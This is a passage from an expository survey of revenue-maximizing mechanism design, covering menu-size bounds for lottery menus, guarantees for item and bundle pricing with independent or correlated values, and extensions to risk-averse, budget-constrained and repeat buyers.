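Rounding without a discount can lose much more revenue. Suppose the seller in the running example rounds A's 50% chance of good 1 up to 51% and keeps the prices the same. C was indifferent between this entry and the bundle, but would now get 3 × 0.51 − 0.5 = 1.03 from the lottery and 1 from the bundle. C switches to the lottery and pays 0.5 instead of 5, so revenue falls from 2.5 to 1. With a 1% discount on every price, C would get 1.035 from the lottery and 1.05 from the bundle, so C would still buy the bundle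 and revenue would be 2.475.

Rounding the probabilities in a menu to shorten it can lose almost all the revenue. If a buyer is certain to value a good at 1, and the menu offers the good for 1 or a 0.1% chance of it for 0.001, rounding 0.1% up to 1% makes the buyer prefer the lottery and cuts revenue from 1 to 0.001. Gonczarowski (2017), in *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality*, calls such a rounding error the "last straw" that makes a buyer switch.

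### Sharper bounds on the length

The guarantee (1 − ε)(R − ε) is useless if the best revenue is below ε, and it requires an upper limit on values. Other results guarantee a fixed percentage of the best revenue or need fewer menu entries. *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan, 2016) allows unbounded values if the goods are independent. In the table, O(k) means at most a constant times k.

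| Result | Buyer and values | Revenue lost | Number of entries that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Nisan | Additive, two goods, values from L to H | A share ε | A constant times log²(H/(Lε))/ε⁵ |
| Dughmi and colleagues | Unit-demand, k goods, values from 1 to H | A share ε | ((log H + log k + log(1/ε))/ε)^O(k) |
| Babaioff and colleagues | Additive, k independent goods, no upper limit | A share ε | (k/ε)^O(k) |
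| Gonczarowski | Additive, two goods, values from 0 to 1, a condition on the density | An amount ε | A constant times 1/ε² |

Hart and Nisan obtain a percentage guarantee by spacing the price levels in equal percentage steps of about ε². With ε = 0.1, the steps are 1%, which gives 463 levels between 1 and 100 and 926 between 1 and 10,000, so squaring the range only doubles the number of levels. They also round the probabilities down and add a small bonus that rises with the price level, which keeps buyers from switching to cheaper entries.

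The bound of Dughmi and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of goods, and they prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example uses a long random list of types, each valuing a random third of the goods highly. The seller can offer each type a random draw from its favourite goods at half their value. Any two types share fewer than half of their favourites, so each type buys its own lottery, and the seller collects half of what the buyer would pay. A menu with a short description cannot record which sets of goods are on the list, so it earns at most a fraction of order 1/log H of the best revenue. A menu with only k entries, which sets the same well-chosen price for each good, already earns a fraction of this order.

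This lower bound holds for every way of writing a menu down, not only listing its entries. It applies to descriptions of up to 2^(k/400) bits, which is over a million bits for 8,000 goods but only two bits for 400. The proven bound is therefore weak for a seller with a few hundred goods. Dughmi and colleagues also show that much shorter menus suffice if all types rank the outcomes in the same order, as when the outcomes are different quantities of one good. For fixed H and ε, the length is then at most a fixed power of the number of outcomes.

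Without an upper limit on values, a 1% error in a probability matters a great deal to a buyer who values the good at a million. Babaioff and colleagues handle this case using the fact that independent goods rarely have extreme values at the same time. Suppose a seller could earn at most 1 on average from each of two goods sold alone. Each good is then worth more than 1,000 with probability at most 1/1,000, because otherwise a price of 1,000 would earn more than 1. Both are worth more than 1,000 with probability at most one in a million, and buyers with such values contribute at most 0.004 to average revenue.

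The seller can ignore such buyers. Each remaining buyer has an extreme value for at most one good, so the most expensive entries can each offer a single good. An argument based on the one-good result reduces these to two entries per good. The other prices are bounded, so the seller can round and discount them.

Babaioff and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using k goods that are each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Charging 1 for each good collects the buyer's entire value, k/2 on average, but this menu has an entry for every nonempty set of goods. Merging entries loses revenue. For example, offering goods 1, 2 and 3 for a price of 2 would suit both a buyer who wants goods 1 and 2 and a buyer who wants goods 2 and 3, but a buyer who wants all three would then pay 2 instead of 3. For large k, a menu that loses less than 1/(10k) of the revenue needs more than 2^(k/10) entries.

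A seller who accepts a larger loss can use a far shorter menu. With 100 of these goods, pricing each one separately earns 50 but takes a menu of about 10³⁰ entries. A single price of 42 for everything sells about 96% of the time and earns about 40. Babaioff and colleagues leave open whether, for a fixed percentage loss, a menu whose length is a fixed power of k is always enough, and say they disagree about the likely answer.

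### How the length depends on the permitted loss

For two goods with values between 0 and 1, simple rounding needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ entries. Gonczarowski reduces this to 1/ε² when the density satisfies McAfee and McMillan's condition from the previous section. Pavlov had shown that, under this condition, some optimal menu gives at least one good with probability 0 or 1 in every entry. The seller then needs to round only the prices. At each rounded price, the seller keeps the best entry that gives good 1 with probability 0, the best that gives it with probability 1, and the corresponding two for good 2. With ε = 0.1, this leaves about 800 entries instead of 40,400, with almost the same guarantee.

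Gonczarowski also proves that the number of entries must sometimes be at least of order 1/ε^(1/4). The proof uses the earlier example in which each value has density 2(1 − x) and the border between buying and not buying is curved. A menu with C entries replaces the curve with at most C straight segments, which leaves gaps of order 1/C². The revenue loss is proportional to the square of the gap, because a wider gap affects more types and loses more revenue on each. The loss is therefore at least of order 1/C⁴.

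These bounds are far apart. For ε = 0.0001 they are 10 and 10¹⁶, ignoring constants, and Gonczarowski leaves the true rate open.

In the example itself, a menu of three entries is almost optimal. The seller can keep the pair, the middle lottery of the infinitely many that include good 2 for certain, and that lottery's mirror image. The new straight border is within 0.0002 of the curve. Applying Gonczarowski's method to this menu shows that the seller loses less than a hundred-millionth of the revenue.

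*Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms* (2020) extends these bounds to a buyer who may take several entries, which limits what the seller can earn. Finite menus can then come within any fixed percentage of the best revenue still possible. For a unit-demand buyer, (k/ε)^O(k) entries are enough.

*Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints* (2026) considers a buyer with a private spending limit as well as a private value. The number of menu entries that suffices grows only as a power of log H, where H is the highest possible value or limit. But a menu that grows too slowly with H can lose almost all the revenue. In one example, the best revenue is at least B²/8, while a menu with m entries earns at most (m + 1)B, and B can be arbitrarily large.

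### Menu size as a measure of complexity

If the buyer and seller both know the menu, the buyer can send the number of the chosen entry. As Babaioff and colleagues explain, this takes log₂ of the number of entries in bits, counting the null lottery and rounding up. No method can do better in the worst case, because c yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2^c outcomes. A menu of 40,400 entries requires 16 bits.

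Measured in bits, the upper and lower bounds on menu length differ only by a constant factor. Raising 1/ε to a power multiplies its logarithm by a constant, so 1/ε^(1/4) and 1/ε⁴ both give a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε). Gonczarowski shows that the number of bits needed grows at this rate for any fixed number of goods above one. With a single good, one bit is enough, since the buyer only accepts or refuses the posted price.

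Shared randomness can reduce communication further. The earlier one-good menu of all lotteries (q, q²/2) is infinite, so no fixed number of bits can identify the buyer's choice. But this menu is equivalent to a posted price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and if the buyer and seller both see the draw, the buyer only has to say yes or no. Babaioff and colleagues do not know how much shared randomness helps with several goods.

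Menu size can overstate how hard a menu is to write or read. A shop that sells 20 goods separately needs 20 price tags, but its menu has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 entries. Babaioff and colleagues show that, when values for the k goods are independent, a seller can earn almost as much as from separate prices with a menu whose length is a fixed power of k. Their construction combines goods with similar prices into bundles. But the exponent in their proof is about 8,194/ε⁵, or over 800 million for ε = 0.1, so for any realistic number of goods the original menu of 2^k − 1 entries is shorter. They note that the constant is far from the best possible.

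Hart and Nisan propose counting only the basic entries from which a buyer can build the rest of the menu by adding probabilities and prices. The additive menu size is the smallest number of entries that suffices. The buyer must also be able to drop any part of a combination. The shop's additive menu size is at most 20.

The inequality for m entries still holds when m counts only basic entries. A buyer includes a basic entry with price t only if they value it at t or more. That buyer would also pay t for all the goods together, so the basic entry earns no more than the bundle would at the same price. A menu of m basic entries therefore earns at most m times as much as the best single entry. For 20 goods sold separately, this lowers the limit from 1,048,575 times the bundle's revenue to 20 times.

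Additive menu size is harder to apply to lotteries, because two entries that each give a 60% chance of the same good would add up to 120%. Hart and Nisan's definition excludes such sums, but a seller could also cap the total at 100% or make two independent draws, which gives an 84% chance of getting the good. Babaioff and colleagues considered several general definitions and found none fully satisfactory.

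*Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* instead counts entries as one if they differ only in which goods they include. If each of the shop's 20 goods costs 1, the menu has 20 entries when counted this way: any one good for 1, any two for 2, and so on. For a unit-demand buyer with independent values, the number of entries needed to lose only a share ε of revenue is then quasi-polynomial in k, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of k but much more slowly than 2^k.

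A seller could also count price formulas instead of entries. A two-part tariff charges a fixed fee plus a constant price per unit, so one formula describes infinitely many entries. But except in ties, a buyer who values every unit equally buys either nothing or the maximum on offer, so the tariff separates buyers into only a few groups. Lahr and colleagues conclude that, for generic distributions, the seller needs infinitely many two-part tariffs with different quantity limits to match the best revenue.

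## Selling at item prices or one bundle price: losses and guarantees

A seller who doesn't want to manage a menu of lotteries can post one price for each good, or one price for the whole bundle. Proving that such prices guarantee a share of the best possible revenue requires comparing them with every procedure the seller could use. The taxation principle makes this possible because each procedure is equivalent to a menu. A proof can therefore start from an arbitrary menu and use only the fact that the buyer chooses an entry they like best.

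If the values of different goods can be correlated in any way, simple prices may earn only a tiny fraction of the best menu's revenue. If the values are independent, item prices always earn at least a third of the best possible revenue from a unit-demand buyer. For an additive buyer with independent values, the better of separate prices and one bundle price always earns at least 40% of the best possible revenue.

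### Building a distribution that defeats simple prices

For two goods and an additive buyer, Hart and Nisan construct distributions of valuations for which selling the goods separately, as a bundle, or by any combination of the two earns an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue. They choose a menu first, then derive the buyer's possible valuations from it.

1. Choose a menu, such as good 1 for 1, good 2 for 2 and both goods for 4.
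2. For each price, find the buyer with the lowest total value who pays at least that much. Type (1, 0) pays 1 and type (0, 2) pays 2. A buyer of both goods must value good 1 at 2 or more, or good 2 alone would be better, and must value good 2 at 3 or more for the same reason. The type is therefore (2, 3), with a total value of 5.
3. Choose probabilities that make the bundle earn the same at every price. The total value should be at least 1 with probability 1, at least 2 with probability 1/2, and at least 5 with probability 1/5. The three types then have probabilities 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5, and the bundle earns 1 whether it costs 1, 2 or 5.
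4. Compute the menu's revenue, which is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 3/10 + 4 × 1/5 = 1.9.

For a menu with prices p₁ < p₂ < … < p_m, let Vₙ be the lowest total value of any buyer who pays at least pₙ, and let p₀ = 0. The menu can earn up to

(p₁ − p₀)/V₁ + (p₂ − p₁)/V₂ + … + (p_m − p_{m−1})/V_m

times as much as the bundle, and no distribution gives it a higher multiple. This is because a buyer who pays at least pₙ has a total value of at least Vₙ. If the bundle earns at most B, the probability of such a total is at most B/Vₙ.

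With two goods and no lotteries, the menu has at most three entries, and Hart and Nisan show that the multiple can't exceed 2.5. Lotteries allow more entries. The following menu uses every combination of the probabilities 0, ½ and 1, with each price ten times the one before.

| Lottery | Price | Type that takes it | Probability of at least this total value | Price increase × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
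| (½, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| (0, ½) | 10 | (0, 20) | 1/10 | 0.90 |
| (½, ½) | 100 | (200, 200) | 1/200 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0) | 1,000 | (2,000, 0) | 1/1,000 | 0.90 |
| (0, 1) | 10,000 | (0, 20,000) | 1/10,000 | 0.90 |
| (1, ½) | 100,000 | (200,000, 200,000) | 1/200,000 | 0.45 |
| (½, 1) | 1 million | (2 million, 4 million) | 1/3,000,000 | 0.30 |
| (1, 1) | 10 million | (20 million, 20 million) | 1/20,000,000 | 0.45 |

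The last column sums to 5.35, the menu's revenue. The bundle earns at most 2, so any list of plain prices earns at most 5.

Finer grids of probabilities increase the multiple without limit. With m lotteries on such a grid, Hart and Nisan obtain a multiple above ½ ln m − 1. This lower bound grows slowly, reaching ten only for menus with more than three billion entries. Any distribution close enough to one of these has a similar gap, so the losses do not depend on exact numbers.

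The best bundle price can earn a tiny fraction of the best revenue only if the buyer's total value varies over an enormous range. Suppose the total value always lies between L and H, and the best bundle price earns B. Since no bundle price t earns more than B, the total value is at least t with probability at most B/t, so its average is at most B(1 + ln(H/B)). A price of L always sells, so B is at least L. No menu earns more than the average total value, so the bundle earns at least a fraction 1/(1 + ln(H/L)) of the best revenue, however the item values are correlated. This fraction is about 30% if H is ten times L, and about 18% if H is 100 times L.

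The same argument works for a unit-demand buyer if the seller charges the same price for every good and the value of the buyer's favourite good replaces the total value.

For unit-demand buyers with correlated values, Briest and colleagues had already proved that lotteries can earn any multiple of the revenue from item prices. Hart and Nisan credit them with the result for three or more goods and prove it for two. Briest and colleagues also showed that with two goods, lotteries earn at most three times as much as item prices if every lottery always delivers one of the goods. The gap with two goods can therefore be unlimited only if some lotteries sometimes deliver nothing.

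### Whether the loss comes from short menus or from certainty

Hart and Nisan attribute the loss to the shortness of the menu rather than to a lack of randomness. By the earlier inequality, a menu of m entries earns at most m times as much as the bundle, so three lotteries can earn at most three times as much, while three plain prices can earn 2.5 times as much. For distributions where the best menu earns a thousand times as much as the bundle, three well-chosen lotteries do almost as badly as three plain prices.

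The comparison is similar with more goods. A seller of k goods who prices every possible bundle offers a menu of 2^k − 1 entries and can earn at least (2^k − 1)/k times as much as by selling only the single bundle. No menu of that length earns more than 2^k − 1 times as much. With ten goods, these factors are about 102 and 1,023. Lotteries might therefore still raise revenue at a fixed menu length, by up to a factor of ten in this comparison, but most of the growth comes from the number of entries.

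For a seller with two goods, the distinction matters little in practice. Plain prices allow only three menu entries (each good alone and both together), so the seller needs lotteries for a longer menu.

### The copies argument for a unit-demand buyer

Chawla and colleagues prove that item prices earn at least a quarter of the best revenue from a unit-demand buyer whose values are independent. Their proof replaces the buyer with k separate buyers, called copies. Copy i wants only good i, values it at vᵢ and acts in its own interest. The seller may serve at most one copy, so the copies compete like bidders in a single-item auction. Let M be the highest revenue the seller can get from them.

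The first part of the proof turns an arbitrary menu into a mechanism for the copies. Let (q(v), p(v)) be the lottery that the original buyer takes, and u(v) the buyer's utility. When the copies report the values v, the seller serves copy i with probability qᵢ(v) and charges it, on average,

aᵢ(v) = p(v) − (the sum of qⱼ(v)vⱼ over the other goods j) + u(v with vᵢ set to 0).

Copy i's utility, its value qᵢ(v)vᵢ minus this charge, equals u(v) − u(v with vᵢ set to 0). Copy i's report does not affect the last term, so the copy prefers the same menu entry as the original buyer and has no reason to lie. Its utility is never negative, because u does not fall when a value rises. No charge is negative either, because a copy with value 0 pays nothing and a one-good mechanism never charges a buyer with a higher value less. The copies therefore pay at most M in total, on average.

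The second part bounds the menu's price. The last term in the formula for aᵢ(v) is never negative, so

p(v) ≤ aᵢ(v) + the sum of qⱼ(v)vⱼ over the other goods j.

Let i be the buyer's most valuable good. Each other good is worth at most the second-highest value, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so p(v) is at most aᵢ(v) plus the second-highest value. A second-price auction among the copies collects the second-highest value. The menu's average revenue is therefore at most what the copies pay on average in the two mechanisms together, which is at most 2M.

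In the airline example, the traveller with values (215, 165) pays $170 for the hidden carrier. Copy A pays 170 − ½ × 165 = $87.50 and the second-price auction collects $165, for a total of $252.50.

The last part shows that item prices earn at least M/2. Chawla and colleagues take this result from earlier work, which proves it with a prophet inequality. Such inequalities compare a gambler, who sees prizes one at a time and must decide when to stop, with a prophet, who knows all the prizes in advance.

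Let rᵢ = vᵢ − (1 − Fᵢ(vᵢ))/fᵢ(vᵢ). This is the bracket from the earlier one-good revenue formula divided by the density, and it measures the revenue the seller gains by serving copy i at value vᵢ. Suppose rᵢ rises with vᵢ; if it doesn't, the proof first averages it over ranges of values. Myerson's optimal auction serves the copy with the highest rᵢ if that rᵢ is positive, so M is the average of the highest rᵢ, counted as zero when it is negative.

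The seller sets T = M/2 and prices each good at the lowest value for which rᵢ is at least T. Let s be the probability that at least one good is worth its price to the buyer. When this happens, the original buyer buys something and pays at least the lowest price among the goods worth buying. The seller therefore earns at least as much as by approaching the copies one at a time, lowest price first, and stopping at the first sale.

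An offer to copy i earns the average of rᵢ over the cases where rᵢ ≥ T, which is

T × Pr(rᵢ ≥ T) + the average of max(rᵢ − T, 0).

The first terms sum to sT over all the offers, because s is the probability of a sale. The seller reaches each copy with probability at least 1 − s, and whether it does so is independent of the copy's value, so the second terms sum to at least (1 − s)(M − T). Since T and M − T both equal M/2, the total is at least M/2. The menu earned at most 2M, so item prices earn at least a quarter as much.

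With two goods whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], M is 5/12. The rule sets both prices at about 0.604 and earns 0.384, almost as much as the 0.385 earned by the best item price, 0.577. The guaranteed revenue, M/2, is only 0.208.

### Values with a shared part, and a better ratio

Independence is a strong assumption for substitutes, since a traveller who badly needs to fly will value every airline highly. Chawla and colleagues also consider values of the form vᵢ = t₀ + tᵢ, where t₀ is the value of getting any good at all, and t₀ and all the tᵢ are independent. They prove that a seller can then earn at least an eighth of the best revenue with item prices.

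The proof treats t₀ as the value of an extra good 0, which the buyer receives along with any other good. This leaves the utility of every lottery unchanged. The seller can serve both copy 0 and one other copy. Let M₀ be the best revenue from copy 0, and M₁ the best revenue from the others. If t₀ is the largest part, the earlier bound still holds. If another part is largest, the second-highest value may count twice, because the buyer can receive both good 0 and one other good. Any menu therefore earns at most 2M₀ + 3M₁.

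The seller can earn M₀ by setting one price for all the goods, since every good is worth at least t₀. Item prices can also earn at least M₁/2, because the shared part raises every value equally and so does not change which good the buyer prefers. The best item prices therefore earn at least 1/(2 + 3 × 2) = 1/8 of the menu's revenue.

For independent values, the factor of 4 stood for over a decade. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, reduced it to 3, and their full proof followed in June 2026. The older proof first bounds the menu's revenue by a mixture of the revenues of Myerson's auction and the second-price auction, which can be as high as 2M. It then compares M with the revenue from approaching the copies one at a time, in the worst order for the seller, which can be as low as M/2. The first extreme occurs when every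 good is worth at least x with probability 1/x, for every x ≥ 1. The second occurs when one good has this distribution and the other is always worth 1. Because the extremes occur for different distributions, Jin and Lu get a better factor by comparing the one-at-a-time revenue directly with the mixture. They use the same pricing rule as before, except that T is a third of this mixture.

This pricing rule can't guarantee a factor better than 3 against that mixture, so a better guarantee would need a different upper bound on menus or a different rule. The true ratio between the revenue of the best menu and that of the best item prices could be much smaller. The worst known example, from Chawla and colleagues, has a ratio of about 1.14. So in the worst case, the best item prices earn between 33% and 88% of the best menu's revenue. The rule's prices can earn as little as half as much as the best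 item prices, but the best item prices are hard to compute.

### Separate prices for an additive buyer

For an additive buyer, the other goods' probabilities can add up to more than 1. With two independent goods there is only one other good, and the inequality for p(v) still gives the guarantee of 50% that Hart and Nisan proved for separate prices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the best revenues from the two goods sold separately. If i is again the more valuable good, the menu's price is at most

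a₁(v) + a₂(v) + min(v₁, v₂).

For any fixed v₂, the charge a₁ comes from a one-good mechanism for good 1, so its average is at most R₁. Similarly, the average of a₂ is at most R₂. When v₂ is the lower value, the last term is what the seller would earn by posting v₂ as the price of good 1, so it contributes at most R₁ in these cases. It contributes at most R₂ in the remaining cases. The total is at most 2(R₁ + R₂), so separate prices earn at least half of the best revenue.

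The proof fails for correlated values because v₂ then contains information about v₁. The one-good mechanism can use a different price for good 1 at each v₂, so its revenue can exceed R₁. In the table of eight lotteries, the type that values good 2 at 4 million always values good 1 at 2 million, but a seller who prices good 1 separately cannot use that information.

Hart and Reny later raised the guarantee for two independent goods to 62%. For the case where the two values also have the same distribution, Hart and Nisan had narrowed the guarantee to between 73% and 78%. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) proved in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* that the exact figure is about 78%.

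Separate prices do worse as the number of goods grows. Cai and Huang give the example of many goods with independent values uniform on [0, 1]. Sold separately, each good earns ¼. The average value per good is almost certain to be close to ½, so a bundle price slightly below the expected total earns almost ½ per good. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that separate prices for k independent goods earn at least a fraction 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) of the best revenue. The guaranteed fraction is 34% for ten goods and 19% for 100. A decline of this kind is unavoidable because the loss grows with the logarithm of k for some distributions.

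Selling only the bundle has the opposite weakness, because a price high enough to profit from a rare high value for one good loses the reliable revenue from another. Suppose good 1 is always worth 1, and good 2 is worth at least y with probability 1/(1 + y) for every y ≥ 0. The bundle then sells at any price p ≥ 1 with probability 1/p, so it earns exactly 1 in expectation. Selling the goods separately at prices of 1 and 99 earns 1.99. With k independent goods, the bundle can earn as little as about 1/k of the best revenue.

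### The better of separate prices and one bundle

A seller who can calculate the revenue from separate item prices and from a single bundle price can choose whichever earns more. Babaioff, Immorlica, Lucier and Weinberg proved that this choice earns at least a sixth of the best revenue for any number of independent goods. They built on an idea of Li and Yao, who split the buyer's value for each good into an ordinary part and a rare high part. The total of the ordinary parts is fairly predictable, so the seller can collect much of it with a bundle price. Separate prices let the seller collect revenue from the rare high values.

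Ma and Simchi-Levi improved the factor from 6 to 5.2 in 2015, and it changed little until 2026. Giannakopoulos and Hahn report that Cogentic, an AI system used by Google researchers, then derived a factor of 3.52 autonomously. They had reached 3.5 themselves at about the same time. *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (Huang, 2026) improved the factor to 2.645. Giannakopoulos and Hahn now have 2.5, which guarantees that the better of item prices and one bundle price earns at least 40% of the optimal revenue. If the goods also have identical distributions, the better of the two earns at least 46%, and the bundle alone earns at least 40%.

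The general guarantee cannot exceed 46%, because Giannakopoulos and Hahn give an example in which another mechanism earns 2.19 times as much as the better of item prices and one bundle price. In a similar example from Huang, the factor is 2.11 and the seller divides the goods into three bundles and prices each one. Neither example uses lotteries, so a seller who finds both simple options disappointing can try other plain prices before turning to lotteries.

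Huang also proves that selling at one bundle price earns at least half of the highest possible revenue if the values are independent and each good is regular, meaning that each additional sale brings in less revenue than the one before. The proof compares how much of the buyer's value goes uncollected under different mechanisms.

Let S be the buyer's total value for all the goods, and let w be S minus the buyer's utility from any given menu. Then w equals the payment plus the expected value of the goods the buyer does not receive. If good i becomes worth a dollar more, the buyer's utility rises by at least qᵢ, the probability of receiving that good, so w rises by at most 1 − qᵢ. A menu can therefore make w vary only by withholding goods. For independent regular values, Huang shows that the average value withheld is at least half the average absolute difference between two independent draws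 of w.

The menu's revenue is the average of w minus the average value withheld, so it is at most the average of the smaller of two draws of w. Since w never exceeds S, the revenue is also at most the average of the smaller of two draws of S, which is what a second-price auction for the whole bundle earns with two independent buyers. Each buyer's value acts as a random posted price for the other, so the auction earns at most twice as much as the best bundle price. The example with 1.99 shows that the factor of 2 cannot be improved, since both goods are regular and raising the price of good 2 brings the ratio as close to 2 as desired.

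### When the seller knows each good's distribution but not the correlation

A seller may have sales data for each good but no record of which buyers wanted both. One approach is to choose the mechanism with the highest worst-case revenue across all possible correlations between the buyer's values for the goods. Carroll showed in 2017 that, for an additive buyer, selling each good separately at its best price does this. The revenue from separate prices is the same under every correlation because the buyer decides about each good separately.

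A unit-demand buyer is harder to sell to, because a cheap good can take sales from an expensive one. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Escaping Cannibalization?* in which two goods are priced at $1 and $1,000,000, and the buyer values them at $1.50 and $1,000,000.25. The buyer gains 25 cents more from the cheap good and chooses it, so the seller earns $1. They also prove that finding item prices that achieve even roughly the best worst-case revenue is NP-hard.

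The seller can use a simple mechanism if every good's value distribution has a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that high values are no more common than under an exponential distribution. The seller offers only the good with the highest median value, priced at that median. That good sells with probability at least ½ however the goods' values are correlated, and the seller earns at least 1/3.5, or about 29%, of the best worst-case revenue.

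### Choosing a simple mechanism

In the table, the guaranteed share is a fraction of the best menu's revenue, except in the last two rows. There, it is a fraction of the highest revenue that any mechanism can guarantee under every correlation. The figures are worst cases, and simple prices can do much better, as the bundle price did in the earlier example of two uniform goods.

| What the seller knows | Buyer | Simple mechanism | Guaranteed share |
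|---|---|---|---|
| One good, any distribution | Either | One posted price | 100% |
| Values may be correlated, with no limit on their range | Either | Any menu of fixed length | None |
| Total value between L and H, any correlation | Additive | One bundle price | 1/(1 + ln(H/L)) |
| Highest value between L and H, any correlation | Unit-demand | The same price for every good | 1/(1 + ln(H/L)) |
| Independent values | Unit-demand | Item prices set by a common threshold T | 33% |
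| A shared part plus independent parts | Unit-demand | Item prices | 12.5% |
| Two independent goods | Additive | Separate prices | 62%, or 78% if identically distributed |
| Any number of independent goods | Additive | The better of separate prices and one bundle price | 40%, or 46% if identically distributed |
| Independent regular goods | Additive | One bundle price | 50% |
| Each good's distribution, but not the correlation | Additive | Separate prices | 100% of the best worst-case revenue |
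| The same, with monotone hazard rates | Unit-demand | Only the good with the highest median, at its median | 28% of the best worst-case revenue |

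## Checking that the buyer and the setting fit the principle

The guarantees in the last section assume a risk-neutral buyer who can afford every entry, buys once, and deals with one seller whose offer is final. If one of these assumptions fails, what the buyer gets can usually still be described by a menu of some kind, but its entries need more detail or the seller has fewer menus to choose from.

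### Attitudes to risk

The proof of the taxation principle requires only that a buyer's ranking of the menu entries depends on the buyer's type and not on the report, so a risk-averse buyer also faces a fixed menu. But a pair (q, p) no longer fully describes an entry, because this buyer cares which payment comes with which good. Each entry has to give the joint distribution of goods and payments.

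*Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (Chawla, Goldner and colleagues, 2018) studies a buyer who undervalues uncertain gains. To this buyer, a gain of g with probability x is worth y(x)·g, where y is convex, y(0) = 0 and y(1) = 1, so y(x) is never more than x. Certain gains and losses count in full. Suppose y(x) = x² and a lottery gives the buyer a half chance of a good they value at 10. If the buyer pays 6 on delivery, the lottery is worth ¼ × (10 − 6) = 1. If the buyer pays 3 in advance, it is worth ¼ × 10 − 3 = −0.5. A risk-neutral buyer would value both at 2. If more people take the lottery when they pay on delivery, the seller can infer that some of them are either averse to uncertainty or short of cash.

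With one good, the best menu for such a buyer consists of entries that sell the good at a set price with some probability, and it may need more than one of them. Suppose the buyer values the good at 4 or 10 with equal probability, and y(x) = x². The seller offers a chance x of the good for 4 on delivery. The high type values this entry at 6x², and so will pay 10 − 6x² to get the good for certain. Average revenue is

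½(4x + 10 − 6x²),

which is highest at x = 1/3. It is then 5.33, compared with 5 from the best posted price. Under extreme aversion, the seller can collect nearly the buyer's whole value. If y(x) = x¹⁰⁰, a 95% chance for 4 and the good for certain at 9.96 earn 6.88, while the average value is 7.

The buyer's utility from such a menu is still a convex function of v, but its slope is y(x) instead of x. The expected payment becomes x·(v − u(v)/y(x)), which is not linear in the probabilities, so the earlier linear program no longer finds the best menu. A single posted price is a reasonable substitute. Chawla and colleagues prove that the posted price that maximizes revenue from a risk-neutral buyer still earns at least a constant share of the best revenue, as long as the buyer gives substantial weight to some probability well below 1. The seller can set this price without knowing y.

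This protection can disappear when the seller sells two goods in sequence and the buyer learns the second value only after the first sale. The best menus for a risk-neutral buyer make the buyer indifferent among all the entries, and the buyer takes the most expensive one. A slightly different attitude to risk breaks these ties. In this setting, no posted-price menu guarantees a constant share of the best revenue for every attitude to risk.

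A similar adjustment applies to the traveller in the first section who assumed the worst about a hidden carrier. A menu still describes the sale, but the seller has to predict choices using the traveller's own rule instead of q·v − p.

### Private budgets

A buyer with a budget w cannot pay more than w, even if the good is worth more to them. *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints* handles this by stating in each menu entry what the buyer pays if they receive the good. All buyers see the same menu, and each picks their favourite among the entries that cost at most their own w on delivery.

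The best menu for one good has at most two entries if the seller knows the budget, but it may have to be infinite if the budget is private, even when the seller knows the buyer's value exactly. Suppose the value is 2 and the budget is uniform on [0, 1]. Take any finite menu, and let t be its lowest delivery price. Buyers with budgets below t buy nothing. The seller can add cheaper entries for them, each with a chance of the good just low enough that buyers who can afford t still prefer the entry at t. Some buyers who paid nothing now pay something, so the seller can improve every finite menu.

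The gain in this example is large. The best single price is ½, which earns 0.25. Adding the option of a 6/7 chance of the good, with ¼ paid on delivery, raises revenue to about 0.30. The best menu sells the good for certain at about 0.787, and for every lower budget w it offers a 1.213/(2 − w) chance of the good, with w paid on delivery. All these entries give the buyer a utility of 1.213, so if ties are broken in the seller's favour, the buyer takes the most expensive one they can afford, and revenue is about 0.426.

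The earlier linear program can miss most of the possible revenue here because it also rules out lies that the buyer could not afford to tell. Suppose 99% of buyers have a value of 101 and a budget of 100, and the other 1% have a value of 102 and a budget of 1. A price of 100 earns 99 per buyer on average. This price violates the program's constraints because the poorer type would gain 2 by claiming to be the richer type, even though the poorer type could not pay 100. The program's best solution is to charge everyone 1.

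A seller who can demand a deposit may earn more than any ordinary menu allows. Suppose there are ten equally likely types, numbered i = 1 to 10, with value 1/i and budget 1 + i/10. Every type can afford to pay its value, and the best posted price earns 0.1. If the seller offers the good at 1/i only to buyers who deposit 1 + i/10, no type can afford the deposit required for a price below its value. Each type then pays its full value and revenue is 0.293, but the scheme fails if buyers can borrow a small amount towards a larger deposit.

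### Repeat purchases

The menu for types A, B and C fails if the buyer can take more than one entry. C gains 1 by buying the bundle for 5, but gains 1.5 + 3 − 2.5 = 2 by buying A's half chance of good 1 for 0.5 and B's good 2 for 2. C can do better by buying A's entry repeatedly until good 1 arrives, which takes two attempts and costs 1 on average. C then pays an expected 3 for both goods instead of 5. Even if A also keeps trying, revenue falls from 2.5 to 2. Plain prices of 3 for good 1 and 2 for good 2 earn 7/3 however often the buyer returns.

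The setting is buy-one if the buyer takes a single entry, as in the theory above. It is buy-many if the buyer may take any number of entries and receives an independent draw from each. Split orders, several accounts for one customer, and unlimited stock sold to people the seller cannot identify can be signs of a buy-many setting.

The taxation principle still holds under buy-many. As in the haggling example, each complete plan, such as "buy A's entry until good 1 arrives", becomes one entry. The resulting menu also works under buy-one rules, because the buyer gains nothing from a second purchase. However, buy-many changes which menus the seller can use. Chawla, Teng and Tzamos (2019), in *Buy-many mechanisms are not much better than item pricing*, call a menu Sybil-proof if, for every collection of entries, a single entry delivers at least the same goods for no more money. Without randomness,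 this means that no bundle costs more than its parts combined.

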